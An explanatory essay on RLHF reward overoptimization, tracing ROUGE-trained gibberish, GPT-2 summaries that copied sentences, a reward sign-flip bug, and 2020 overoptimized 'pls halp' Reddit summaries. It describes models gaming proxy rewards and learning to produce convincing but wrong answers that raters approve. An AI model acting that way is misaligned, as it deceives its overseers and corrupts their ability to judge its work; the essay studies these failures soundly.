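# How human raters judge reward-optimized language model outputs: bizarre or convincing

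## What raters judge when a model is trained on their approval

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and drawing from those probabilities. Its first training, on a very large body of text, teaches it to continue text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may not be a helpful or true answer. Developers therefore usually add a stage in which raters (also called labelers, annotators or evaluators) judge the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of output the raters approve of. The best-known form of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

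Raters can't read everything a model writes during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) ran its training algorithm on two million generated texts, guided by at most 60,000 human judgments. The algorithm therefore optimizes a learned estimate of raters' approval. When this optimization goes far enough, the model sometimes produces text that any reader can see is strange, and sometimes wrong answers that readers accept.

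### From comparisons to a penalized reward

RLHF starts with people comparing outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had raters read a Reddit post and two short summaries of it, then mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier asked raters to pick the best of four outputs, so that a rater could judge more than one pair after reading a prompt once. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to InstructGPT, a general assistant. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the assistant to imitate before anyone compared outputs. They acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and the researchers,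 rather than "human values" in general.

Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model. This is a second network, usually built from the same language model, that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts it so that the gap between two outputs' scores predicts which one a rater would pick. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the gap is the predicted log odds that the rater picks the higher-scoring output, so a gap of 0 means a 50% chance of either choice, a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance of the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

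Finally a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that its outputs score well. It does not maximize the reward model's score alone. For a prompt x and an output y, the quantity it maximizes is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the output, and π_base(y|x) is the probability given by the base model, which is the model before reward optimization. The logarithm is large when the trained model produces an output that the base model would almost never have produced. Its average over the trained model's outputs is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the base model's, so the second term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty.

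Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, raters judged only style, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model without the penalty, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment as the reward, it wrote continuations such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

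### True quality, the rater's verdict and the proxy reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that casual descriptions of RLHF treat as one. True quality is how well an output does what the developers want, for instance whether a program works, and establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit. The rater's verdict is what one person concludes in the minutes available. The proxy reward is the score that the algorithm optimizes, which in ordinary RLHF comes from the reward model. The verdict substitutes for true quality and the proxy reward substitutes for the verdict because each is easier to obtain than what it replaces, but either can be inaccurate.

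Training may find outputs that have a high proxy reward but low true quality. This may be because the reward model makes a mistake that no rater would. It learned from a limited number of comparisons, and its scores can be close to arbitrary on text unlike the text in those comparisons. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, mentions models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model's training raises the score. Raters don't share that quirk, so they reject the output.

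But the reward model may also predict raters' approval accurately. If raters tend to approve long, confident answers whether or not they are right, an accurate reward model will score such answers highly, and the language model will produce more of them. Raters who then check the output have the same weakness that the training exploited, so it looks good to them. A wrong output that a rater accepts as right is a convincing error.

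An output is bizarre, as the term is used here, only if the rater sees on reading it, before checking any fact, that it is strange or bad. Raters may also reject a fluent answer after looking something up and finding it false, so a rejected output isn't necessarily bizarre. The room for convincing errors depends on the task. When raters pick the happiest continuation of a story, their judgment is very nearly what the training is meant to capture, so there is little for them to get wrong.

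Wen and colleagues argue that misleading a rater is harder for a model than exploiting the proxy it is trained on. The training algorithm optimizes the proxy directly but has no access to the later rater's verdict, so a trick that raises the proxy score must also work on the rater. That seems right for crude proxies, such as a count of words shared with a reference summary, but it is less reassuring for good ones. If a reward model predicted raters' judgments perfectly, they would approve every output it scored highly, including the wrong answers. Better reward models therefore remove bizarre outputs but not convincing errors.

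The KL penalty is lopsided too, as a little arithmetic brings out. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the model that best trades reward against penalty:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Take β = 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, and imagine a kind of gibberish that the base model produces once in a million outputs. For the best trade-off to include it once in ten, the reward model must score it about 0.58 above everything else, which corresponds to predicting that raters would prefer it 64% of the time. Now imagine a fluent but fallacious style of argument that the base model already produces once in a hundred outputs. To get that to one in ten takes an advantage of only 0.12, or a predicted preference of 53%. The penalty measures distance from the base model, and a wrong answer in good prose isn't far away. (These figures describe the theoretical optimum.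 Ziegler and colleagues found their trained models well short of it.)

In overoptimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality, or the preference of actual raters, falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized model scores higher even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Tracking only rater preference will reveal the decline if the outputs have become bizarre, but if they have become convincing and wrong, preference may keep rising and the decline will look like an improvement.

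### Which question the rater answered

The findings depend a good deal on what researchers ask. They mostly ask raters which of two outputs is better, whether an output is correct, or how good it is on a scale. Most studies never ask whether the output looks strange, the one question that would identify a bizarre output directly.

Raters who are asked which of two answers is better can pick a winner even when both are wrong, and they must decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy against everything else. Stiennon and colleagues give an example, hand-picked from comparisons on which their raters disagreed. A woman writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The other is accurate but misses most of the point. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and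 three chose the accurate one. The four could have chosen it without believing it was accurate, because they were asked only which summary was better.

The same gap appears across many outputs in Ouyang and colleagues' results. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models still made things up in 21% of cases, down from 41% for GPT-3. A reader could not infer either of these figures from the preference rate.

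Asking raters whether an output is correct comes closest to measuring its true quality, provided someone has established the right answer independently. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps from 0 to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. These ratings don't measure style, since a rater may find a program ugly and peculiar and still rightly judge that it works.

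Rating scales can measure different qualities separately. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and under their rubric, an entirely made-up summary can earn a 7 for coherence. The coherence question ("how coherent is the summary on its own?") is about as close as these studies come to asking about strangeness, but it isn't very close, because a text can be perfectly clear and still be an odd thing to have written. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up, partly because scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing model's output. The same score could therefore mean different things early and late in training.

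Ratings and pairwise choices agreed only weakly in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which collected 1–7 ratings of individual outputs and, separately, choices between pairs of the same outputs, with ties allowed. Over 500 pairs, the two methods agreed in 40.6%. In 14.2%, the output with the higher rating lost the direct comparison. In the remaining 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the proportions of ties and wins alone would produce agreement in about 33% of pairs.

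Some of that mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of the question. Even when asked the same question, the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The pairs on which ratings and choices conflicted also tended to be close in quality. Still, the question could change which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, used each to pick the best of 64 outputs, and measured how often raters preferred the picks to a reference model's answers. When raters compared outputs directly, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When raters scored outputs one by one, the six-point lead disappeared.

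An overoptimized model's preference rate does not establish whether its outputs were bizarre or correct. To find out whether the text looked strange, readers often have to judge the published samples themselves.

### One hundred outputs

Even with the right question, a single number can mislead. In an invented example, the base model gets 50 of 100 questions with known answers right, and a rater approves 35 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 45%. The error rate, the share of all verdicts that are mistaken, is 25%, because the rater rejected 15 right answers and approved 10 wrong ones. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, is 20% (10 of 50).

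Now the developers apply RLHF. The model still gets 50 right, but approval rises to 55%. Here are two ways that could happen.

| | Base model | After RLHF: rater accepts more of everything | After RLHF: rater can't tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 50) | 35 | 40 | 28 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 50) | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| Approval rate | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Error rate | 25% | 25% | 49% |
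| False positive rate | 20% | 30% | 54% |

The two outcomes have the same approval rate, and both look like a ten-point improvement even though the model has not improved. In the middle column, the rater has become more lenient, approving 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, up from 70% and 20%. The gap between the two rates is still 50 points. A more confident tone on every answer might have this effect. In the last column, the gap has shrunk to two points, so the rater can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. That is the expected result if training specifically made wrong answers look better, or removed the mistakes that had helped raters recognize them.

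The false positive rate rises in both cases, so a rise alone does not show that raters have lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The error rate does separate the two cases here, but only because half the answers are right. If the model had got 20 right and 80 wrong, the same shift toward leniency would have raised the error rate from 22% to 28%, even though the rater was just as discerning. In that shift, approval goes from 70% to 80% for right answers and from 20% to 30% for wrong ones. It is safer to look at the approval rates for right and wrong answers side by side.

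Comparing false positive rates before and after training can also mislead, because the model may get different questions wrong each time. If training fixes the mistakes that raters found easy to catch, the remaining mistakes will be the hard ones, and the false positive rate will rise even though no individual answer has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues, who measured these rates before and after RLHF, dealt with this by computing the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

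## 2017 to 2019: unreadable summaries, and copied ones that raters liked

Before researchers trained reward models on raters' comparisons, they often used a formula as the reward. In automatic summarization, the usual formula was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts. None of the three checks whether the sentences are grammatical or complete.

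### Training on word overlap

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as a reward to train a network to summarize news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. They first trained it in the ordinary way, to predict each next word of the dataset's short reference summaries, and then applied reinforcement learning. For each article, the network wrote one summary by drawing words at random from its own probabilities and another by always taking the most likely word. Training made the random summary more probable if it scored higher on ROUGE-L than the other, and less probable if it scored lower. They also trained a mixed version that combined the ROUGE reward with the original word-prediction objective.

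Their raters, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, took no part in the training. For each of 100 test articles, a rater saw the article, the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. The rater scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and for relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts). Five raters scored each summary.

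| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote by far the least readable summaries. For example, its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts normally and then breaks down: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' summaries of the same article scored 41.58 and 44.00. The reference summary contains "Lewis Hamilton has" and "race", so ROUGE counts the overlap, and it does not penalize sentence fragments. This is a clear case of bizarre output, because a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about motor racing.

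Relevance fell by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for readability, presumably because raters could still make out the main events in the broken text. Adding the word-prediction objective repaired the prose, much as the KL penalty keeps text coherent in RLHF. Combining ROUGE with other rewards may also work. In *SummEval* (2020), a re-evaluation of published summarization systems, three raters who had written about summarization gave an average fluency score of 4.86 out of 5 to one system that combined ROUGE with two other rewards, and 4.79 to the human-written references.

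The repaired summaries could still be false. In the Button example, the mixed model wrote "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races were a run in which Nico Rosberg had beaten his team-mate, Lewis Hamilton, only once. Paulus and colleagues asked raters about readability and relevance but not accuracy, so the mixed model's better scores don't show how often its summaries were wrong.

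### GPT-2 learns to copy

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the formula with raters' choices. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 and bought judgments from Scale AI, a company that supplies paid raters. They trained one summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail and another on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with their writers' own summaries. Raters read a text and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers told them to look for summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own, and to mark a summary down for any information that the text didn't contain. The instructions did not mention copying.

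The main models used 60,000 of these choices. The researchers collected them throughout training so that raters kept seeing the current model's output, and they retrained the reward model 19 times. Each comparison in the final evaluation used 1,024 texts. For each text, three raters chose between two summaries, and the majority decided.

The table combines their results with the figures for novel sentences from OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The "imitation" model learned from the reference summaries, without feedback from raters. Each cell gives the result for TL;DR first and CNN/Daily Mail second.

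| Source of the summary | Sentences absent from the text | Accurate, of 30 | How often the feedback-trained model beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training on feedback | 96% / 92% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Imitation | 97% / 84% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Imitation, then feedback | 94% / 70% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Feedback only | 29% / 2.5% | 26 / 29 | |
| Human-written reference | 99% / 97% | not reported | 96% / 84% |
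| First three sentences of the text | 0% by construction | not reported | 45% / 40% |

Raters preferred the feedback-trained model's summary to the human-written one on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, rather than to write better than people. Of the alternatives in the table, only a rule that copies the first three sentences beat it.

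The copying was somewhat selective. On news, 78% of the model's summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues interpret this selectivity cautiously. GPT-2 also skipped such openings before any training on feedback, so the reward model may have learned little more than to reward copying.

ROUGE scores rank some of these models in the opposite order from the raters. On news, raters preferred the feedback-trained model to the imitation model 80% of the time, although it averaged 28.7 across the three ROUGE measures and the imitation model averaged 31.1.

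### Accuracy or a shortcut

The model may have copied because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying. GPT-2 occasionally copied before training, and its summaries were accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. The researchers' own check of 30 summaries per dataset supports this explanation. They found 26 of the feedback-trained model's Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of the imitation model's, which often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The samples are small, but the difference is large. The check also complicates the idea that optimizing for approval produces falsehoods, since the two models that had no rater feedback often wrote plausible but false summaries.

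OpenAI's researchers found the human-written references accurate and better than the copied sentences at conveying the overall message, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why raters preferred the copies. Their second explanation is that raters wanted to work quickly and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Raters can quickly find a copied sentence in the article, but to check a paraphrase they have to understand both texts.

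The quality control would have had trouble catching this. Scale mixed benchmark questions, on which several trusted raters had agreed, into the ordinary work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But the benchmark summaries came from GPT-2 before training, and the model's summaries came to look different as training changed it. A rater could therefore have taken care over the benchmarks and rushed the rest. It is unknown whether anyone did. Ziegler and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the raters' preferences and do not report watching raters at work.

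Later evidence makes the inference look weaker for news articles. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their raters much more closely, yet these raters also preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Much of the lead came from length, but at equal length the copied sentences were still estimated to score slightly higher than the reference, at 5.68. The researchers then examined the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which a rater had favored the copied sentences by three points or more. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information missing from the article in 10, probably because the references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

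The three experts in *SummEval* likewise scored the articles' first three sentences above the reference summaries on all four of their scales, including 4.14 to 3.77 for relevance. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) notes that the fourth sentence of many articles in the dataset is "scroll down for video", and that the first three sentences of those articles are often an adequate summary. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), however, participants ranked the human-written summaries best overall, ahead of the articles' opening sentences. Still, a rater who chose the copied news summary in 2019 may have been right.

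The shortcut is a better explanation for the Reddit results. Ziegler and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of a post to the reference 97% of the time, but when Stiennon and colleagues tested simple copying rules on Reddit posts with their closely trained raters, the rules did poorly. However, the references had changed as well as the raters. The later project filtered posts for quality and kept only those with summaries in a narrow range of lengths. The earlier one included references such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", for a post of several paragraphs about a musician. Preferring a copied paragraph to that doesn't show that a rater was lazy. A fair test would compare a copied summary with an equally accurate and complete paraphrase, and many of the references were too poor for that comparison.

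Most of the copied summaries stated true things, so even on the shortcut explanation they were not convincing errors in the strict sense. If the raters made a mistake, it was about how well the copies summarized the text. But as with convincing errors, the raters approved of the outputs, the researchers who looked more carefully did not, and the model learned from the raters' approval.

### How far raters and researchers agreed

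Ziegler and colleagues had two of the researchers answer 100 of the questions that five raters had already answered, for Reddit summaries and for a separate task in which raters chose the most positive continuation of a story. With four options, random answers would agree 25% of the time. The paper gives two versions of the result. Its main text puts agreement between researchers and raters at 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries, and agreement among researchers at about 60%. A table in the appendix gives the same 38% and 46% as agreement between one rater and another, with these figures for the rest:

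| Agreement on the best of four | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with rater | 38% | 46% |
| Researcher with rater | 44% | 38% |
| Researcher with researcher | 62% | 61% |

In either version, raters agreed with the researchers much less than the researchers agreed with each other. The appendix seems likely to be right, since it separates all three pairings, and if so, the two tasks also differ. If raters were applying the researchers' standard carelessly, two raters would agree less often than a rater and a researcher, because both raters would be making mistakes. The sentiment figures fit that pattern. On Reddit summaries, however, raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which is what would happen if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold.

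This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researcher–rater figures have a margin of error of five points either way, and all the summaries in the check came from GPT-2 before training, when it copied far less. The distinction still matters for what a developer should do, because collecting several judgments per question averages out carelessness, but a standard that raters share remains and passes into the reward model.

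It also carries over into the evaluation, which is why Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to test a model on the same group of raters who trained it. Their own finding that raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time is open to the same objection, and they published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

*SummEval* also found a gap between paid raters and specialists. Five Mechanical Turk raters and three experts scored the same summaries of 100 news articles, and the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. But in their first round, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the Mechanical Turk raters did. Their agreement became respectable only after a second round, in which they revisited disputed scores and could see each other's answers.

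### Gibberish from the same project

Ziegler and colleagues report both bizarre outputs and ones that raters approved in a single paper, so the history isn't a simple progression from one to the other. The bizarre outputs came from the run without a KL penalty, in which an automatic classifier of Amazon reviews supplied the reward. The model answered three unrelated story excerpts with variations on "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated this kind of text 99.97% likely to be positive. The researchers also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which produced different gibberish with the same score. No raters judged these samples, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing them.

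With the penalty in place and raters' choices as the reward, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations raters preferred to GPT-2's on 88% of excerpts, and to those of a model trained on the review classifier on 77%. Each continuation looks ordinary on its own. In one, a police constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see his visitors. But seven of the nine randomly drawn continuations that the paper prints from this model mention a smile, and none of the nine from GPT-2 before training do. A rater comparing continuations of one excerpt would have little reason to find a smile odd. The pattern is noticeable only when someone reads many outputs together, which the raters were not asked to do.

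The project's worst outputs were fluent text caused by a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced incoherent text, but according to Ziegler and colleagues, the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while being trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had instructed raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Raters could immediately recognize this text as bad, but their low ratings now reinforced it. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop the training, like the cord any worker can pull to halt a Toyota assembly line.

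## 2020: over-optimized Reddit summaries that raters rejected

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer that copied sentences, which their raters liked but the researchers did not. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters. They trained a summarizer that worked well, and also optimized other models much harder against a reward model to find out when raters would stop liking the results.

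### Raters trained to agree with the researchers

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. New raters started with paid practice comparisons, and after some of these they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. In the main work, raters first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post. They then compared how well the summaries captured the post.

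Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters. Raters could ask about difficult cases in a chat room or during office hours, and the researchers dismissed the worst performers. The 2019 project had gathered judgments continuously during training, but this time the researchers sent raters questions in large batches.

Raters and researchers compared pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the human-written references. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These figures don't establish that the raters were more reliable, but the gap between the two groups had closed. When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, either because discussion exposed mistakes or because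 colleagues tend to defer to one another.

The researchers chose and coached the raters to match their own judgment, so agreement between the two groups can't reveal a flaw that both overlook.

### How far the reward could be trusted

Raters chose the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries over the references 61% of the time, and the finished 6.7-billion-parameter model's about 70% of the time. They chose the summaries of an imitation-only model ten times the size of the smaller one 43% of the time. The two finished models ended up 18 and 14 nats, respectively, from their base models, the imitation models they started as.

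For the overoptimization experiment, the researchers trained a range of summarizers against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as in the main runs, and varied β, the weight of the KL penalty. A β of 0.10 led to a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 to 9.4 and 0.05 to 19.0. The summarizer that produced the project's best-known samples reached 250 nats.

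Raters compared the summarizers' outputs with the references. The reward model's scores also predicted the result of this comparison, because the researchers had shifted them so that the references averaged 0. With light optimization, raters preferred the summaries more as the reward rose. With more optimization, they preferred the summaries less than predicted, and eventually they liked summaries less as the reward rose. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written references, so summaries optimized past that point scored higher than nearly all of the references.

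Falling behind the prediction is a much less serious problem than reversing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the proxy score is true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Among outputs with a given proxy score, each extra point of proxy then brings on average

Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

points of true quality. If the error varies as much as the quality does, half of every apparent gain is real. Harder optimization then delivers less than the score promises, but it never makes the outputs worse. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently from this, for example by being large and favorable on some unusual kind of text.

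A divergence of 250 nats allows for unusual text. It means that a typical summary was about 10^108 times more probable under the trained model than under the base model. Spread over the task's limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is a factor of about 180 per token, compared with about 1.5 for the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model, at 18 nats. With the usual β of 0.05, the penalty on a 250-nat summary would be 12.5 points of reward. To offset that, the reward model would have to predict that raters would choose the summary about 268,000 times for every time they rejected it. The researchers must have set β far lower to reach 250 nats.

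Later researchers have often measured this curve without raters. Gao and colleagues needed more judgments than they could afford to buy, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They found the same rise and fall. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at e times that distance. By this formula, a model loses everything it gained once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Varying the KL penalty changed only how far along the curve training went, much like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. A gold model's score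 can locate the turning point, but it can't establish whether a person would have noticed anything odd about the text.

The 2020 curve is based on human judgments, but raters only said which summaries they preferred, so the evidence that the summaries were strange has to come from their text.

### Eight summaries from the far end

Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from the 250-nat model beside the human-written references. All eight contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and some version of the non-word "thoghtwise". All eight finish with a plea that includes "pls", and five end in "pls halp".

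In one post, an athletic 28-year-old in San Jose who does flips off bridges and on his snowboard asks whether he is too old to start gymnastics. The reference summary gives his age, sex, city and wish to learn in one plain sentence. The overoptimized summary describes a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, "citing logistics reasons", which harms his progress "both personally and academically".

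The summary is inaccurate as well as oddly written. The man gives no logistical reasons and doesn't mention any studies, and the summary leaves out his actual question. In clean prose, it might read, "I'm 28 and keep putting off gymnastics for logistical reasons, which is hurting my fitness and my studies." Raters could reject the original for its spelling and swearing alone, but they would have to check this version against the post to find the errors.

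OpenAI also prints another summary of the same post, which is readable and has a much smaller fault that a quick reader could easily miss. Its question about whether it is too late to start includes the phrase "given I live in San Jose CA", which wrongly implies that the city is the obstacle.

Stiennon and colleagues call the overoptimized summaries "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies" but add that they still convey the rough gist. That is fair for a post about a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge, since the summary complains about a landlord delaying a fridge repair. For another post, the reference summary says that the writer left a password saved on the computer and that their replacement at work watches Netflix all day. The overoptimized summary mentions an employee who "stubbornly postponees replacement" but leaves out the password and Netflix, so it is generous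 to say it conveys the gist.

Still, even the worst summaries vary with the post, unlike the sentiment gibberish of 2019, which was nearly the same for every story. The summarizer kept the topic while changing nearly everything else, probably because the reward model would have given a lower score to a summary that ignored the post. In a separate test, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a post's own title above the title of another post from the same forum 98.8% of the time.

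### Where the pleas may have come from

The reward model's training data contained nothing like these summaries. Only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 comparisons involved a summarizer trained by reinforcement learning, and that summarizer was just 1.8 nats from its base model. The over-optimized summaries came from a model 250 nats away, so the reward model's scores for them were extrapolations.

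The final plea has a more specific explanation. Most posts in the dataset ask for advice, nearly two thirds of them about relationships, and the researchers told raters that a good summary should serve the same purpose as the post. A summary is therefore often right to end with a request for help. The paper's appendix includes three sample posts that ask for advice, and all six of the finished models' summaries of them read well and end in a question such as "What can I do to fix this?"

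But a reward model can learn to reward the request itself. The researchers took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34% of the time. If the reward model behind the curve had the same bias, heavy training against it may have produced "pls halp". This is a guess, since the test may have used a later reward model, and it doesn't explain the triple question marks.

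The researchers did use some of the optimized summarizers to improve the next reward model. Its training data included about 12,000 comparisons involving summarizers that had moved between 3.8 and 19 nats. In about 8,700 of these, both summaries came from the same summarizer. The reward model can use such pairs to separate good outputs from poor ones, but it learns little from them about a habit that both summaries share. If both summaries end in "pls halp", the rater's choice gives no evidence against the phrase. The reward model needs comparisons with summaries that lack the phrase to learn that it is bad.

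### Why raters could reject them

Raters compared each optimized summary with a reference written by the person who had posted the story. They gave the references a perfect overall score only 23% of the time and usually preferred summaries from the finished models. But the references were in normal English, so raters had no reason to put up with words like "thoghtwise" in the optimized summaries.

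A summary had at most 48 tokens and a post at most 512, so a rater could read both in a few minutes without outside knowledge.

Having the source text also helps raters catch errors in fluent prose. The researchers tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, including one about an airline that removed a family from a plane because their toddler wouldn't sit still. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary ends by stating that the incident "was later determined to have been justified". The rater gave it 7 out of 7 for coherence but 4 for accuracy. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary attributes the same judgment to the airline and received 7 for both. Odd prose didn't cause the low accuracy score, so a rater without the article could have found this kind of error convincing.

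The effect of the raters' training is less clear. Untrained readers would surely have rejected the 250-nat summaries too. Training probably helped more when two summaries were close in quality, and optimization seems to have made such pairs more common. Raters agreed with one another 71% of the time when both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, and 60% of the time, plus or minus six points, when both came from the finished model of the same size.

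The published samples come from the finished models, at 14 and 18 nats, or from the extreme at 250. None come from the range in between where raters' preference began to fall, which is the most informative part of the curve. The summaries there may have been slightly garbled, fluent but less accurate, or merely repetitive. Repetition would be the hardest of these to notice in single comparisons, as with the smiles in the 2019 story continuations. Lambert's lecture slides on RLHF list stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" among the signs of overoptimization in early chat models.

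### A preference for length

The project also found that its reward models undervalued edits that shortened a summary, a fault that produced no strange text. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve summaries with small edits, and other raters chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. Overall, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favored the edited version almost as often as raters did, 82.8% of the time against 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model favored it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for raters. (A table in the appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the model and the raters favored it about equally often, at 89.2% and 88.6%.

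Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from who wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then set the lengths equal. This adjustment lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's preference rate against the references from 70% to 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its advantage over the imitation model of the same size.

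Some of this is legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage was closely tied to the overall score. The researchers' instructions also ranked conciseness below capturing the essence of the post, clarity and accuracy. But the reward model went further than the raters did. Like the quirk behind "pls halp", this was an error that people didn't share. Raters can still miss such an error here, because a summary with a few unnecessary words looks normal, and they compare it with a reference rather than with the tighter version that would have been better.

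Correcting for length doesn't prevent overoptimization, at least in some later methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and measures quality by GPT-4's choices. A length correction changed how much quality the models gained for a given KL divergence, but quality still eventually declined, and the decline may have become worse.

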